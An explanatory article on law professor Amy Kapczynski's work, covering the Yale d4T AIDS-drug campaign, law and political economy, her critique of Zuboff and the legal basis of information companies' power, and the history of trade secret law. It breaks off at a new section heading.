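# Amy Kapczynski on informational capitalism, law and political economy, and AI regulation

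## From access to medicines to law and political economy

Amy Kapczynski is a professor at Yale Law School who studies the legal sources of corporate power, first in the drug industry and later among companies that trade in data. Kapczynski co-founded the Law and Political Economy Project and its blog. Law and political economy (LPE) is an approach to legal scholarship that studies how law distributes economic power, and its adherents judge law by equality and democracy as well as efficiency. Kapczynski's central claim about technology is that law builds the power of information companies such as Google, and some of that law keeps democracies from changing it.

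Kapczynski's arguments began with an AIDS drug, and most of her work concerns patents, software, data, speech and corporate secrets. She has written about machine learning, but mainly as one tool that information companies use, so much of what her work implies for regulating AI must be inferred from her arguments about other subjects.

### A patent at Yale

In July 2000 Kapczynski attended the World AIDS Conference in Durban, South Africa. According to Salon's *Amy and Goliath* (2001), she realised during a panel on the side effects of HIV drugs that many of the women listening had no drugs at all. The few South Africans there who had treatment got it through clinical trials, and the companies behind the trials were suing the South African government over a law that would let it override drug patents.

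Kapczynski started at Yale Law School soon afterwards. Yale held the patent on one of the drugs, d4T (also known as stavudine or Zerit), and earned about $40 million a year by licensing it exclusively to Bristol-Myers Squibb. That December, Doctors Without Borders asked the company's South African division for permission to import generic copies. The division replied that company policy was to rely on its patents, according to KFF Health News' *Advocates, Students Lobby Yale University to Allow South Africa to Import Stavudine*. The charity then asked Yale, whose licensing office answered in February 2001 that only Bristol-Myers Squibb could respond.

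Kapczynski worked on the problem with another law student, Marco Simons, and with Toby Kasper of Doctors Without Borders. Kapczynski did the legal research, asked for the licence contract, which Yale refused to release, tipped off the student newspaper, and approached William Prusoff, the pharmacologist who had discovered that d4T worked against HIV. On 9 March Kasper used the legal research to argue that Yale was breaking its own licensing policy, which required such deals to benefit society. Two days later Prusoff publicly backed the students in an interview with the *New York Times*. Bristol-Myers Squibb then announced that it would not enforce the patent against cheap generic d4T in South Africa. Yale Daily News reported at the time that the announcement came on 14 March; Salon puts it a day later. No drug company had made such a concession on an AIDS drug before. In April the industry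 dropped its lawsuit against South Africa.

It is hard to say how much of this the students caused. A company spokesperson denied that the protests drove the decision, but Salon inferred from the timing that they did. Kapczynski told Salon that a price cut was already under consideration.

Critics' more serious complaint was that profits from patents pay for the next drug. Salon's own figures undercut much of that argument in this case. Buyers worldwide spent $3.7 billion on AIDS drugs in 2000, and Africa, Asia and Australia together accounted for only $108.5 million, or about 3 percent, so patents in South Africa were contributing almost nothing to research. The industry's real fear was that patients in rich countries would ask why they paid $10,000 to $15,000 a year for a combination of drugs that an Indian manufacturer offered for $350. Robert Goldberg, a health policy analyst at the National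 Center for Policy Analysis, also predicted that thieves would take half of any free drugs sent to Africa and that generics would leak into European markets. The sales figures don't bear on those predictions, and price was certainly not the only obstacle. Within days of the industry's retreat, South Africa's health minister said that supplying AIDS drugs would not be a priority.

The outcome depended on the wording of Yale's d4T licence, which the public could not read. Yale's director of licensing later told Yale Daily News (2015) that the licence had no pricing clause, which left the university without leverage when the price went up. Yale afterwards adopted a default of not filing patents in poorer countries, and in 2014 it got some provision for global access into nine of its eleven exclusive licences, but it still kept the terms confidential. Kapczynski went on to address secrecy itself,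 campaigning for the release of drug-trial data.

Kapczynski taught at Berkeley before joining the Yale faculty in 2012, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile, *Amy Kapczynski*. At Yale, Kapczynski leads the Global Health Justice Partnership with Alice Miller and Gregg Gonsalves and helps run its clinic, whose projects have included access to hepatitis C medicines and to PrEP, the drugs that prevent HIV infection. In the LPE Project's profile, also titled *Amy Kapczynski*, Kapczynski credits HIV activists with the insight that politics determines who is healthy, and with the view that political change requires the people worst affected to gain power themselves.

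### Access to knowledge

While patients fought patents on medicines, programmers marched against software patents in Europe, farmers protested against patents on seeds, and students campaigned against the reach of copyright. Some of them began to call their common cause "access to knowledge", which became the name of a 2000s movement that joined campaigns on medicines, software and culture.

In *The Access to Knowledge Mobilization and the New Politics of Intellectual Property*, Kapczynski (2008) treated the movement's existence as a puzzle. The economist Mancur Olson had argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups in which each member has little at stake. On that theory, drug companies and film studios should nearly always defeat patients and programmers. Yet the movement had secured the first amendment to a core World Trade Organization agreement,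 helped cut the price of AIDS medicines in developing countries by more than 95 percent, and helped block a European directive that would have confirmed a broad range of software patents.

Kapczynski drew her explanation from the sociology of "framing". People have to work out what their interests are, and who shares them, before they can act on them. A farmer with a grievance about seeds and a programmer with one about code have no obvious reason to cooperate until someone describes both grievances as one problem. Businesses need such descriptions too, and industry had earlier organised around the idea of intellectual property in much the same way.

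Kapczynski compared law to a gravitational field because activists who want courts and treaty bodies to act must argue in legal terms, and over time those terms can alter what they ask for and bring them closer to their opponents. Kapczynski did not conclude that activists should always resist this pull, but the comparison was an early warning that a movement does not fully control its own slogans. The campaign against the European directive was already a worrying case, since large corporations with money in open-source software had supported it.

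Two years later, Krikorian and Kapczynski (2010) collected writing from and about the movement in *Access to Knowledge in the Age of Intellectual Property*. In the preface, they asked whether file sharers, farmers and people with HIV could find common cause, and what might split them. Kapczynski ended her own chapter, *Access to Knowledge: A Conceptual Genealogy* (2010), by asking what kind of freedom the movement was demanding. Nobody in the movement had a settled answer, which mattered later.

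### Three ways to pay for knowledge

Knowledge is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, so a company that spends millions on a new drug will lose to copiers unless the law stops them. Patents and copyrights solve this problem by letting the producer charge more than the cost of a copy, and producers then use the prices buyers are willing to pay to decide what to make next. Kapczynski's *The Cost of Price* (2012) criticizes legal scholars' habit of starting from this solution and arguing only about its details, such as how long a patent should last. It compares intellectual property with two alternatives. Governments can pay for knowledge directly, through grants, contracts or prizes, and people can produce it in common and share it, as Wikipedia's volunteers do.

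Kapczynski argued that economists give no general reason to consider intellectual property more efficient than these alternatives. Patents exclude people whom it would cost nothing to serve. They also set off races in which several firms secretly pursue the same invention and all but the winner waste their effort, as SpicyIP's *Looking beyond IP Internalism* (2012) explains. Government officials, however, may not know which inventions are possible or what they would be worth.

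If efficiency doesn't settle the choice, other values matter, including fairness and privacy. Prices measure what people can pay, so a system guided by them will neglect diseases of the poor even when it works as intended. The privacy argument is less obvious. Kapczynski (2014), in *Intellectual Property's Leviathan*, gives the example of people who would pay $2 for a new Beyoncé album but not $10. At a single price of $10 they go without, although another copy would cost the seller almost nothing. The seller could serve everyone by charging each buyer a different price, but would need personal information to know what each would pay. A system that relies on prices therefore creates a standing reason to collect data about buyers, and anyone who wants it to run more efficiently has a reason to approve.

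This argument was about the economics of songs and medicines, and Kapczynski did not present it as one about AI, but it also applies to any seller that can estimate what a particular person will pay. She connected it to platforms in 2020, suggesting that companies want data largely to get as much profit as they can from each customer.

*The Cost of Price* shifts the burden of proof to those who defend high drug prices as the cost of innovation. They have to show that public funding would have produced less, and the evidence for such a general claim was thin. The paper does not prove that the alternatives are as efficient as patents, and does not really try to, as a former research assistant of Kapczynski's observed on the patent law blog Written Description (2012).

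The same blog post lists YouTube beside Wikipedia as an example of production in common, a comparison that has aged badly. Volunteers made the videos, but YouTube belongs to Google, which earns its money from advertising and collects data on viewers to sell ads. Making the content free did not prevent the data collection that Kapczynski had blamed on price.

### Second thoughts about openness

By 2014 Kapczynski had begun to criticise the movement's own assumptions. *Intellectual Property's Leviathan* is about neoliberalism, which in this literature means the view that well-being is best served by strong property rights, free markets and free trade, with government itself run on market lines. Defenders of strong patents relied on a neoliberal picture of the state as clumsy, ill-informed and easy to corrupt. Kapczynski noticed that many advocates of the commons, who hoped to escape both market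 and state, relied on it too. This picture undermined both positions, because it takes a competent state to grant and enforce patents or to protect the commons.

Kapczynski's fuller self-criticism came in a 2020 review essay, *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, which assessed books by Shoshana Zuboff and Julie Cohen and set out a theory of how law gives information companies their power. Kapczynski wrote as a member of the open-access movement and admitted to having used its language. Scholars and activists had seen overly strong copyright as the main threat to freedom online and had demanded openness as the cure. Some hoped that free software would do more for people's independence than labour law could. The demands for openness did not stop new concentrations of private power, and Kapczynski thinks they probably contributed to them.

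The essay's example is Android, Google's phone system, which includes open-source software written in part by thousands of unpaid volunteers. Anyone may copy and change that software, but Google keeps its app store and main services closed, and phone makers who want them must accept Google's conditions. Control moved to the closed parts of the product, and the volunteers' work became a free input to a business that depends on collecting data. Kapczynski also points to legal campaigns. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, won the first ruling that software is speech, on behalf of an academic who wanted to publish encryption code. The group's opposition to regulating internet intermediaries often matched what Google wanted.

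The weaker half of the claim, that openness was no defence against private power, seems clearly right, as Android shows. The stronger half is harder to support, because a company as rich as Google could have written a closed phone system and might have ended up with much the same power. Kapczynski doesn't settle exactly how the demand for openness helped, or whether things could have gone differently. But Kapczynski's lesson, that weakening one kind of property right does little if the rest of the market's legal structure stays the same, doesn't depend on the answer.

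### The Project and its argument

LPE began as a class after a group of Yale law students approached Kapczynski. Seventeen students attended the first day, most of them about to start their last semester. One recalled in The New Journal (2021) that people wanted to understand where legal thought had fallen short. The blog grew out of this seminar in 2017. That November, Britton-Purdy, Kapczynski and Grewal published its founding text, *Law and Political Economy: Toward a Manifesto* (2017), which described a time of crises and accelerating inequality. Critics date the Project to the same time but stress its politics. *The Law and Political Economy Project: A Critical Analysis*, published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, ties its start to the election of Donald Trump and notes that Lina Khan, who contributed early on as a student, went on to chair the Federal Trade Commission.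 The blog later became an outlet for writing on technology and AI.

Jedediah Britton-Purdy, David Singh Grewal, Kapczynski and K. Sabeel Rahman set out law and political economy as a scholarly framework in *Building a Law-and-Political-Economy Framework* (2020). They called the outlook they wanted to replace the "twentieth-century synthesis". Lawyers who hold it treat the economy as a separate sphere governed by efficiency and keep questions of economic power out of public law.

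The idea that the economy is separate from politics is older than the synthesis. In the early twentieth century, US courts struck down economic regulation as interference with natural rights of property and contract. Scholars known as the legal realists replied that those rights were not natural. Robert Hale pointed out that in any bargain each side threatens to withhold what it owns, and the threat works because the state will enforce ownership. If that is right, no market can be "free of government", because government has already decided who can threaten whom. The courts gave up the old doctrine in 1937. According to Kapczynski and her three co-authors, the law-and-economics movement later restored the separation between politics and the economy, basing it on efficiency instead of natural rights.

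Under the usual test of efficiency, called Kaldor-Hicks after two economists, a change is efficient if the winners gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Kapczynski illustrates it with a city deciding where to put a park. If residents of a rich district would pay $5 million for the park and residents of a poor district would pay $2 million, it goes to the rich district. Residents of the poor district may want the park just as much, or more, but they have less money to offer for it.

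The synthesis then divides legal work in two. In fields they consider economic, such as contracts and antitrust, lawyers accept the existing distribution of property and ask what would be efficient. In public law, above all constitutional law, they largely leave economic power aside, according to the LPE Project's short summary. So an antitrust lawyer can leave inequality to politics, and a constitutional lawyer can leave it to the market. A shorter essay by the same four authors, reposted by Transcend as *How Law Made Neoliberalism*, traces particular doctrines to this outlook. Its examples include *Citizens United*, which enlarged the role of money in politics, and the "colorblind" reading of the Constitution, which the essay argues helps keep structural racism in place.

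They propose that lawyers put power ahead of efficiency, equality ahead of neutrality, and democracy ahead of keeping politics out of economic decisions. In a 2023 interview, The Syllabus' *Amy Kapczynski on how the law and neoliberalism changed each other*, Kapczynski described how courts in antitrust cases came to judge mergers and monopolies largely by their effect on consumer prices. A free social network looks harmless by that measure, and so does a shop as cheap as Amazon. A lawyer who began with power would ask what such a company can do to its workers, to the sellers who depend on it, and to the country's politics.

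### Why not just tax the rich?

The best objection from law and economics accepts the goal of equality but disputes the method. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made it in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994). If the city puts the park in the rich district and taxes that district $3 million for the benefit of the poor one, both are better off than if it had put the park in the poor district out of fairness. The rich district gains $2 million instead of nothing, and the poor district gets $3 million instead of a park worth $2 million to it. Taxes do discourage work, but a legal rule that systematically favours poorer people also reduces the reward for getting richer, and it puts the park where it is worth less. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that legal rules should aim at efficiency and leave fairness to the tax system.

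LPE authors reply in part that the $3 million is hypothetical. Kapczynski and the co-authors suggest that redistribution through taxes seemed plausible partly because the theory took hold in a period of strong growth, when large transfers looked politically possible. Kapczynski adds that the theory's own leaders stopped using wealth as the measure of a good society. Richard Posner came to call that project a "doomed" effort, and Kaplow and Shavell moved from wealth to welfare. In practice, though, analysts go back to counting dollars because they can measure them. *The Cost of Price* argues that, in the special case of knowledge, the advice to maximise first and redistribute later has little force if patents were not the efficient choice to begin with.

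None of this refutes Kaplow and Shavell if a government really will make the transfer. In that case, their method is hard to improve on. The dispute is over whether it will, and the strongest LPE answer would be that companies enriched by an "efficient" rule use their money to defeat the tax that was meant to follow. That claim about politics needs evidence, case by case. *Law and Political Economy*, an article subtitled "Missing Markets, Missing Law, and Missing Political Economy" and hosted by the International Center for Law & Economics, criticizes LPE scholars for lacking a coherent theory and failing to engage with empirical research. The criticism has some merit here, because the framework article offers a set of questions and a history of ideas but doesn't show how often redistribution fails, or why.

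A different worry, from the left, is that LPE has a critique but no vision. The interviewer for The Syllabus suggested to Kapczynski that neoliberalism had a real, even utopian appeal, including to people it harmed. Friedrich Hayek saw the market as a way to hold a complicated society together, and the interviewer doubted that redistribution or a stronger administrative state could inspire anyone in the same way. Kapczynski largely agreed, and recalled hearing efficiency presented in law school as a neutral technique that would let people get along and each have what they wanted, and seeing why that attracted people. As an alternative, Kapczynski pointed to the philosopher Martin Hägglund's book *This Life*, in which freedom means having time to use as one chooses, together with a duty to share the work that nobody wants to do. Kapczynski would build politics around care and let voters design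 the rules of markets.

That is more a general direction than a plan. In the same interview, Kapczynski was most specific about medicines, and named two public ventures as grounds for hope: a World Health Organization-backed facility in South Africa to produce mRNA vaccines, and California's project to make its own insulin.

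## How law creates the power of information companies

To redesign the rules of markets, voters need to know which rules matter. Kapczynski tried to identify those that matter for technology companies in *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, her March 2020 review of Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and Julie Cohen's *Between Truth and Power*. She thought Zuboff had described Google's business extremely well but misunderstood where its power comes from. She drew most of the material for a different explanation from Cohen's book.

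### Two names for the same economy

Surveillance capitalism is Zuboff's term for business models that collect data on behaviour to predict and shape it. Zuboff dates it to 2002, when Google discovered that the records of searches and clicks it had been using to improve search results could also predict which ads a person would click on. More data improved these predictions, and better predictions brought in more advertising money, so Google and its imitators sought data from phones, televisions, cars and thermometers. Zuboff fears that companies able to predict what people do will learn to control it. Her examples include Pokémon Go, a phone game that sent players to shops, some of which had paid to be destinations, and a Facebook experiment that raised voter turnout by changing messages in millions of people's feeds.

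Informational capitalism is a broader term, which Cohen took from the sociologist Manuel Castells. It means production for profit that gets its productivity mainly from processing information. Castells contrasted it with agricultural economies, which depended on land and labour, and industrial ones, which depended on new sources of energy. Google's ad business fits the definition, and so do drug research, finance and film. Cohen adds that trade in such an economy moves onto platforms, which are intermediaries that connect buyers, sellers or users through a network they control. The Sears catalogue was a platform, but Amazon is a more powerful one because every sale passes through its own computers.

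The broader term, informational capitalism, covers problems that have little to do with spying on individuals. A marketplace becomes more useful as more people join it, so merchants can't easily leave Amazon, even though Amazon watches their sales and competes with them. In an example about labour, Kapczynski describes how US law relaxed its limits on trademark licensing, which let McDonald's closely control the work of hundreds of thousands of people while denying that it employed them. That arrangement required a change in the law but no data on customers.

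### The case against Zuboff

Zuboff holds up Apple as a good company, which makes its money from devices and mostly leaves its customers' data alone. She mentions Apple's tax avoidance, factory conditions and collusion to hold down wages, but only as "missteps". Kapczynski, building on a review by the critic Evgeny Morozov, answers that an economy of companies like Apple would still have monopolies and badly treated workers. Zuboff also tells of a repo man who came to take an elderly couple's car, learned that they were choosing between medicine and car payments, and paid the debt himself. Kapczynski was astonished that Zuboff used this as an example of humane capitalism, since nobody can count on meeting such a man.

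Kapczynski expects the worst harm to fall on people who already have little power, such as disabled people who lose support because of an automated program, or defendants whose bail depends on a flawed algorithm. Zuboff, by contrast, writes about what information companies do to "us", as if everyone were equally exposed.

Zuboff claimed that owning the means of changing behaviour would be the main source of wealth and power in this century. That claim depends on how well those means work, even if a book about one danger doesn't have to cover every other.

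The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Sandra Matz and colleagues published in 2017. They ran Facebook ads worded to match the personalities of the people they targeted, who numbered over 3.5 million according to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* (2019). The researchers reported up to 50 percent more purchases from matched ads, but the absolute effect was tiny. Kapczynski cites a calculation by Yochai Benkler and colleagues that producing one additional purchase required targeting about 7,700 people. In an election, an effect of that size would influence a few hundred voters in a whole state, even if a campaign could target everybody.

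These numbers are compatible because so few people buy anything after seeing an ad that 50% more is still very few. An advertiser who can cheaply reach 100 million people may be delighted with 13,000 extra sales. The figure of 7,700 is therefore good evidence against mind control, which is all Kapczynski needs to show, but poor evidence that targeting is a waste of money.

Even the small effect may be an overestimate. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that the experimenters had not randomly assigned people to ads. Facebook's software chooses who in an audience sees an ad, so the groups may have differed in age or sex as well as in the ad they saw. The original team answered in *Reply to Eckles et al* that such software could distort field studies in general but was highly unlikely to explain their results. Byron Sharp and colleagues noted that only two of the five experiments had worked,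 and suspected that the successful ads were simply better ads.

The measurement problem has outlasted that dispute. *Can You Trust Your ​Ad Data?* (American Marketing Association, 2025) warns that the tests platforms offer for comparing two ads do not support causal conclusions as a randomised experiment would, because a platform may deliver the two ads to different kinds of people. Targeting does seem to have some effect. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) drew on 1,552 political messages that had run on Facebook in the UK, and found that ads matched to people's personality kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned readers about the targeting. The experiments measured persuasiveness, not votes.

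Kapczynski did not dismiss Zuboff's worry and expected the techniques to improve, but her other criticisms hold either way. Cory Doctorow took a similar view in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, where he rejects the idea of a "mind-control ray" and blames monopoly instead. Kapczynski treats monopoly as one result of a longer list of legal choices.

### Why taking data is not lawless

Kapczynski disputes Zuboff's claim that lawlessness was a critical reason for Google's success. Zuboff compares Google to British capitalists in distant colonies, where no law restrained them, and American lawyers routinely say that nobody owns data. Kapczynski replies that if the law lets one person take something and gives others no right to stop it, that is a legal rule, with winners and losers. For example, a rule that fish belong to whoever lands them is a fishing law. This point has been familiar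 since the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld wrote about rights in 1917. In *Nader v. General Motors* (1970), New York's highest court held that merely gathering public information about a person did not amount to the privacy wrong of intrusion. Decisions like that one gave companies their freedom to collect data. Calling the result lawless obscures those decisions, which makes them hard to reverse.

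Data, unlike oil, does not exist until someone decides what to record, builds an instrument to record it, and sorts the results into categories. The popular comparison between the two is therefore misleading. A taxi ride in 1990 might have left a line in the driver's log, but the same ride today leaves a route, a price and a rating because a company designed an app to produce them. This is why Kapczynski calls data "a social relation". The record exists because of an arrangement between people, and the law helps determine who may watch whom and who keeps the results. On this view, neither the company nor the passenger has a natural claim to the record, and the public may decide what happens to it. A legislature could accept this view and still leave the data with the company.

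One of Kapczynski's examples of such a decision is *Moore v. Regents of California* (1990). John Moore had leukaemia, and doctors at the UCLA Medical Center removed some of his cells during an operation to which he had consented. Without his knowledge, they developed the cells into a cell line, a stock that keeps reproducing in the laboratory, and the university patented it as a way to make proteins potentially worth billions of dollars. Moore sued, claiming that they had taken his property. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about interests that might affect their medical judgment, but that Moore had no property claim to the cells. The majority feared that such claims would destroy the economic incentive to do medical research.

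Kapczynski points out that Moore's cells became a commodity despite the ruling in *Moore*, which some scholars read as a refusal to treat the body as one. In her account, the ruling merely prevented Moore from sharing in the proceeds. Justice Broussard, who dissented in part, complained that the defendants could keep the full value of cells they had allegedly obtained by improper means. He proposed that courts protect research without that result by sparing researchers who did not know how the cells had been obtained and by adjusting damages to reflect what each side had contributed.

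The court in *Moore* did not rule on data, so Kapczynski relies on an analogy when she describes the case as canonical for the information economy. In both settings, the organisation that does the processing keeps the value, and its defenders appeal to innovation. The analogy explains well who profits, but it gives little reason to think that people would gain much from owning their data, since a platform could make them sign away ownership in the terms they already accept.

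### A worked example: trip records

A ride-hailing company such as Uber has records of where and when each trip began and ended and what it cost. A rival, or a researcher who studies drivers' pay, might want those records.

**Copyright** does not protect the facts in those records. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that a publisher could copy listings from another company's phone book, because copyright protects an original selection or arrangement of facts but not the facts themselves. Anyone who lawfully obtained the trip records could reuse what they contain.

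**Technical control** makes the full records hard to obtain, because the company keeps them on its servers. Riders and drivers can see their own trips, but they can't see everyone else's or work out how the software sets a fare.

**Contracts** restrain riders and drivers, who can each observe some of the trips. They must accept terms that they cannot negotiate, and those terms can forbid them to collect data from the app or study how it works. The company can rely on these terms because courts came to enforce "click-wrap" agreements, which a user accepts by clicking a button. Nearly everyone who can observe the trips has agreed to the terms. This matters because a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, which is why legal scholars long considered contracts a weak way to control information.

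**Trade secret law** applies to some people who haven't signed a contract with the company. If an engineer leaves with a copy of the company's trip records and passes it to a rival that knows where it came from, the company can sue the rival. It must show that the records are valuable because they are secret and that it took reasonable steps to protect that secrecy. Passwords and confidentiality agreements count as reasonable steps, so the company's technical barriers and contracts help create its legal right. A rival may still collect equivalent data independently, but it would need millions of trips of its own.

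**Computer-misuse law** added the threat of prosecution. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who use a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In 2020 Kapczynski wrote that the act made some violations of a website's terms a crime. On that reading, a driver who collected data for a study the terms forbade risked prosecution as well as losing their account.

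The Supreme Court weakened this last step a year later in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The court held that he had not exceeded his access, because the act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse the parts they may enter. A driver who studies screens the app ordinarily shows to drivers is therefore much safer from prosecution, but someone who breaks into the company's servers is not. The court left open whether a written policy, as opposed to a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits.

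Companies kept some legal control over data after *Van Buren*. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that the analytics firm hiQ had probably not broken the computer-misuse law by copying public profiles from LinkedIn, but later that year a trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. This supports Kapczynski's account of how the rules work together. None of them makes a company the owner of the facts, but a company that loses the protection of one rule can still keep control through the others.

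Other parts of the law leave outsiders with few ways to challenge what the company does. Antitrust courts focus on prices, which makes the power of platforms hard to see, a point Kapczynski takes from a 2017 article by Lina Khan. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, let companies harvest data if they gave notice and obtained consent, even if the notice was long and unreadable. Even health records, which US law protects unusually well, can be sold freely once the seller removes identifying details. The drug company Roche bought Flatiron Health, which pools such records, in a deal worth $1.9 billion. Federal law also shields platforms from most claims over what their users post, though that matters far more to Facebook than to a ride-hailing company.

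### Encasement

Legislatures could change most of these rules through ordinary statutes. They could narrow trade secret law, make certain click-wrap terms unenforceable, or repeal the platforms' immunity. The most original part of the essay is about law that would obstruct such changes.

Kapczynski calls this encasement, the historian Quinn Slobodian's term for the legal protection of markets from democratic majorities, which neoliberals in Geneva wanted states and treaties to provide. She identifies three ways information companies can get similar protection. They can argue that a law forcing them to disclose trade secrets takes their property, for which the Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires compensation. They can argue that software and data are speech, which the First Amendment protects. And they can lobby for trade agreements that forbid countries from restricting cross-border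 data flows. Cohen's book mentions all three, but it was Kapczynski who grouped them as ways of keeping economic power beyond voters' control.

### Would different laws have produced different companies?

The most direct published criticism of the essay is the engineer David Rosenthal's *Informational Capitalism* (2020). Rosenthal accepted most of the legal history but disputed the claim that volunteers' labour powers Android. Paid developers do well over 85 percent of the work on the Linux kernel, the core of Android, and the unpaid share fell from 14.6 percent in a 2012 count to 8.2 percent in a later one. Companies pay for open software because they expect to benefit from it. Rosenthal also thought that without the campaigners for openness, each technology giant would have its own closed operating system and network protocols, which Kapczynski would like even less. The correction about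 labour is important because it makes Android look more like a shared business investment than volunteer work that Google exploited. It doesn't affect the point that Google controls Android through the parts it keeps closed.

A harder problem for Kapczynski's argument is that Google and Facebook also dominate in Europe, where privacy law is stricter than in the United States and where, since 1996, the European Union has given database makers a property right that American law lacks. Kapczynski puts Google's share of searches at 89 percent in the United States and about 92 percent worldwide. Since the results are so similar under such different laws, the economics of networks may explain more than the law does. A search engine costs a lot to build but little to extend to one more user, and a social network gains value as it grows. Kapczynski acknowledges both tendencies.

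One decent reply is that the laws these companies rely on differ less than the headline privacy rules do, since European courts also enforce standard contracts and protect trade secrets. Another is that the companies were already huge when Europe's current privacy regulation took effect in 2018. China is a sharper comparison, because its government blocks Google and Facebook, and law there clearly helped decide which companies would dominate. But China ended up with giant platforms too, which suggests that law can more easily determine who holds this kind of power than whether anyone does.

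In *Introduction*, an essay on platforms and the law, Cohen (2018) rejected the idea that technology follows a single path to which law must adapt, arguing that interested parties shape both and that the well-resourced ones have many opportunities to do so. That is plausible, but it makes it difficult to test the thesis that law creates the power of information companies, because law, technology and wealth all change together. Kapczynski makes a strong case that these companies could not hold their power in its present form without particular laws. But the essay does not compare countries, which could show how much weaker the companies would be under other laws.

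In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), Cohen gives another reason for Europe's difficulties, arguing that the biggest technology companies are unusually willing to defy regulators because a few very rich men control them personally. Google and Facebook have two classes of shares, which let their founders keep most of the votes while owning a smaller part of the company, so other shareholders can't remove them. When a regulator fines the company, the founders rarely pay personally. Governments also depend on these companies for software and data storage, which discourages strict enforcement. Cohen's examples of defiance include investigations that the European Commission opened in March 2024 into whether Alphabet (Google's parent company), Apple and Meta (Facebook's) were breaking the EU's Digital Markets Act.

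This extends Kapczynski's thesis in one way, since company law creates the two classes of shares. It also makes the problem harder to remedy, because better rules achieve little against a company that can ignore them without serious consequences. But the share structure can't be the whole explanation. Cohen notes that Apple's founders gave up control before the company went public, yet Apple was under investigation along with the others. Cohen doubts that the usual tools for regulating corporations can work against personal power of this kind, and thinks lawmakers will have to invent new tools or rediscover old ones.

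## Corporate secrets and the public's right to know

Rules are also hard to enforce when nobody outside a company knows what it is doing. Kapczynski (2022) argues in *The Public History of Trade Secrets* that companies have turned trade secret law, a law against dishonest competitors and employees, into a way to withhold information from the public. Google claimed that the water and energy needs of a new data centre in North Carolina were trade secrets. Uber and Lyft made the same claim about their drivers' names, and Apple and Microsoft made it about figures on the diversity of their staff. Bank of America lost when it made the claim about executive bonuses, many of them paid from public bailout money.

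### From fair dealing to property

US trade secret law grew out of disputes like *Peabody v. Norfolk* (1868). Peabody showed a secret textile process to an employee, Norfolk, who signed a promise not to reveal it and then took it to a competitor. The Massachusetts court sided with Peabody, but added that someone who keeps a process secret has no exclusive right to it against the public, or against people who learn of it honestly. In 1917 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that such cases should start from the breach of confidence, not from property. On this view, a legislature that publishes a secret does nothing wrong, because it hasn't betrayed an employer or cheated a rival.

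Courts also used to protect fewer things as trade secrets. The *Restatement of Torts* (1939), an influential summary of the case law, reserved full protection mainly for things like formulas and machines, and gave less to facts such as salaries and contract bids. Protection expanded as lawyers came to see trade secrets as intellectual property, a way to reward investment. A model statute completed in 1979, which 49 states have adopted in some form, extended the term "trade secret" to valuable "information" of any kind. Almost any fact a company withholds might qualify, and outsiders who want to prove otherwise need evidence that only the company has.

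This account slightly simplifies the history. The *Peabody* court itself used the word "property", though for a limited right, and the 1979 statute made companies prove that their information was secret, which not every court had required.

The legal scholar Mark Lemley made an influential case for the newer view in 2008. He argued that without legal protection, companies would spend too much on guarding their secrets and be afraid to share them with business partners, so protection encourages both invention and sharing. The approach can also help employees, since a court must ask whether there was a real secret before it punishes anyone for disloyalty.

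Kapczynski answers that legal protection depends on a secret's value to its holder, not to society, so the law can protect an ingredient that is profitable because it is addictive. The law also covers information that companies would have produced anyway, and it has no time limit. Neither argument settles the empirical question of whether trade secret law encourages more invention than it prevents. But Lemley's reasons mostly concern rivals and employees, so a legislature could accept all of them and still decide that smokers should know what is in a cigarette.

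### Monsanto and the cigarette makers

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets were property under the Constitution's Takings Clause. Pesticide companies must give the government safety studies before they can sell a product, and Monsanto objected to a 1978 law that let regulators publish such data and let competitors rely on it under certain conditions. The Court held that whether the government had to pay for revealing trade secrets depended on what Congress had told companies when they handed over the data.

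Between 1972 and 1978, Congress let companies mark data as trade secrets and promised to protect them, so revealing those data could be a taking. After 1978, companies knew that regulators might publish their data, so Monsanto had no claim. It also had no claim for the period before 1972, when Congress had promised neither secrecy nor disclosure. Kapczynski relies heavily on this last ruling. If companies have no right to secrecy when Congress is silent, the decision protects only those that received an express promise.

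Kapczynski would narrow the case further by counting only promises from Congress, because she thinks an agency should not be able to sign away the public's right to know. She also suggests that the case might cover only the use of secrets to help competitors, not their publication to inform the public. The main reading, which depends on the promise, fits the decision well, but this suggestion fits it badly because the promise the Court enforced also covered publication.

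A federal appeals court read *Monsanto* much more broadly in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A 1996 Massachusetts law made cigarette manufacturers report their additives to the state, which could publish the information if this might reduce health risks. Nobody had promised the companies secrecy, but the court found a taking and permanently blocked the law. The majority reasoned that pesticide makers in *Monsanto* had received something valuable for their secrets, including several years in which competitors could not rely on their data, while Massachusetts offered cigarette makers only the right to sell a legal product.

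Kapczynski finds this distinction unconvincing, since a company in either position could keep its secrets by not selling. The controlling opinion also raised a stronger objection, that the constitutional protection is worth very little if a state can defeat a claim to secrecy by announcing that it will publish. Kapczynski accepts that result for information about products, because she thinks companies have no right to enter a market on their own terms.

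Companies have often lost similar cases since *Reilly*, and few such disputes reach a published decision. Kapczynski suspects that the threat of a lawsuit matters more than the rulings. Nevada passed a law declaring that drug prices were not trade secrets. The industry sued, the state reinterpreted the law to forbid publishing anything deemed a trade secret, and the industry settled. In Texas, fracking companies, which inject chemicals underground to extract gas, claimed secrecy 10,120 times in reports on 12,140 operations. Lobbying probably explains part of this, as Kapczynski acknowledges for fracking, but Nevada retreated in direct response to a takings suit.

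### Syrup, fertilizer and the nature of a product

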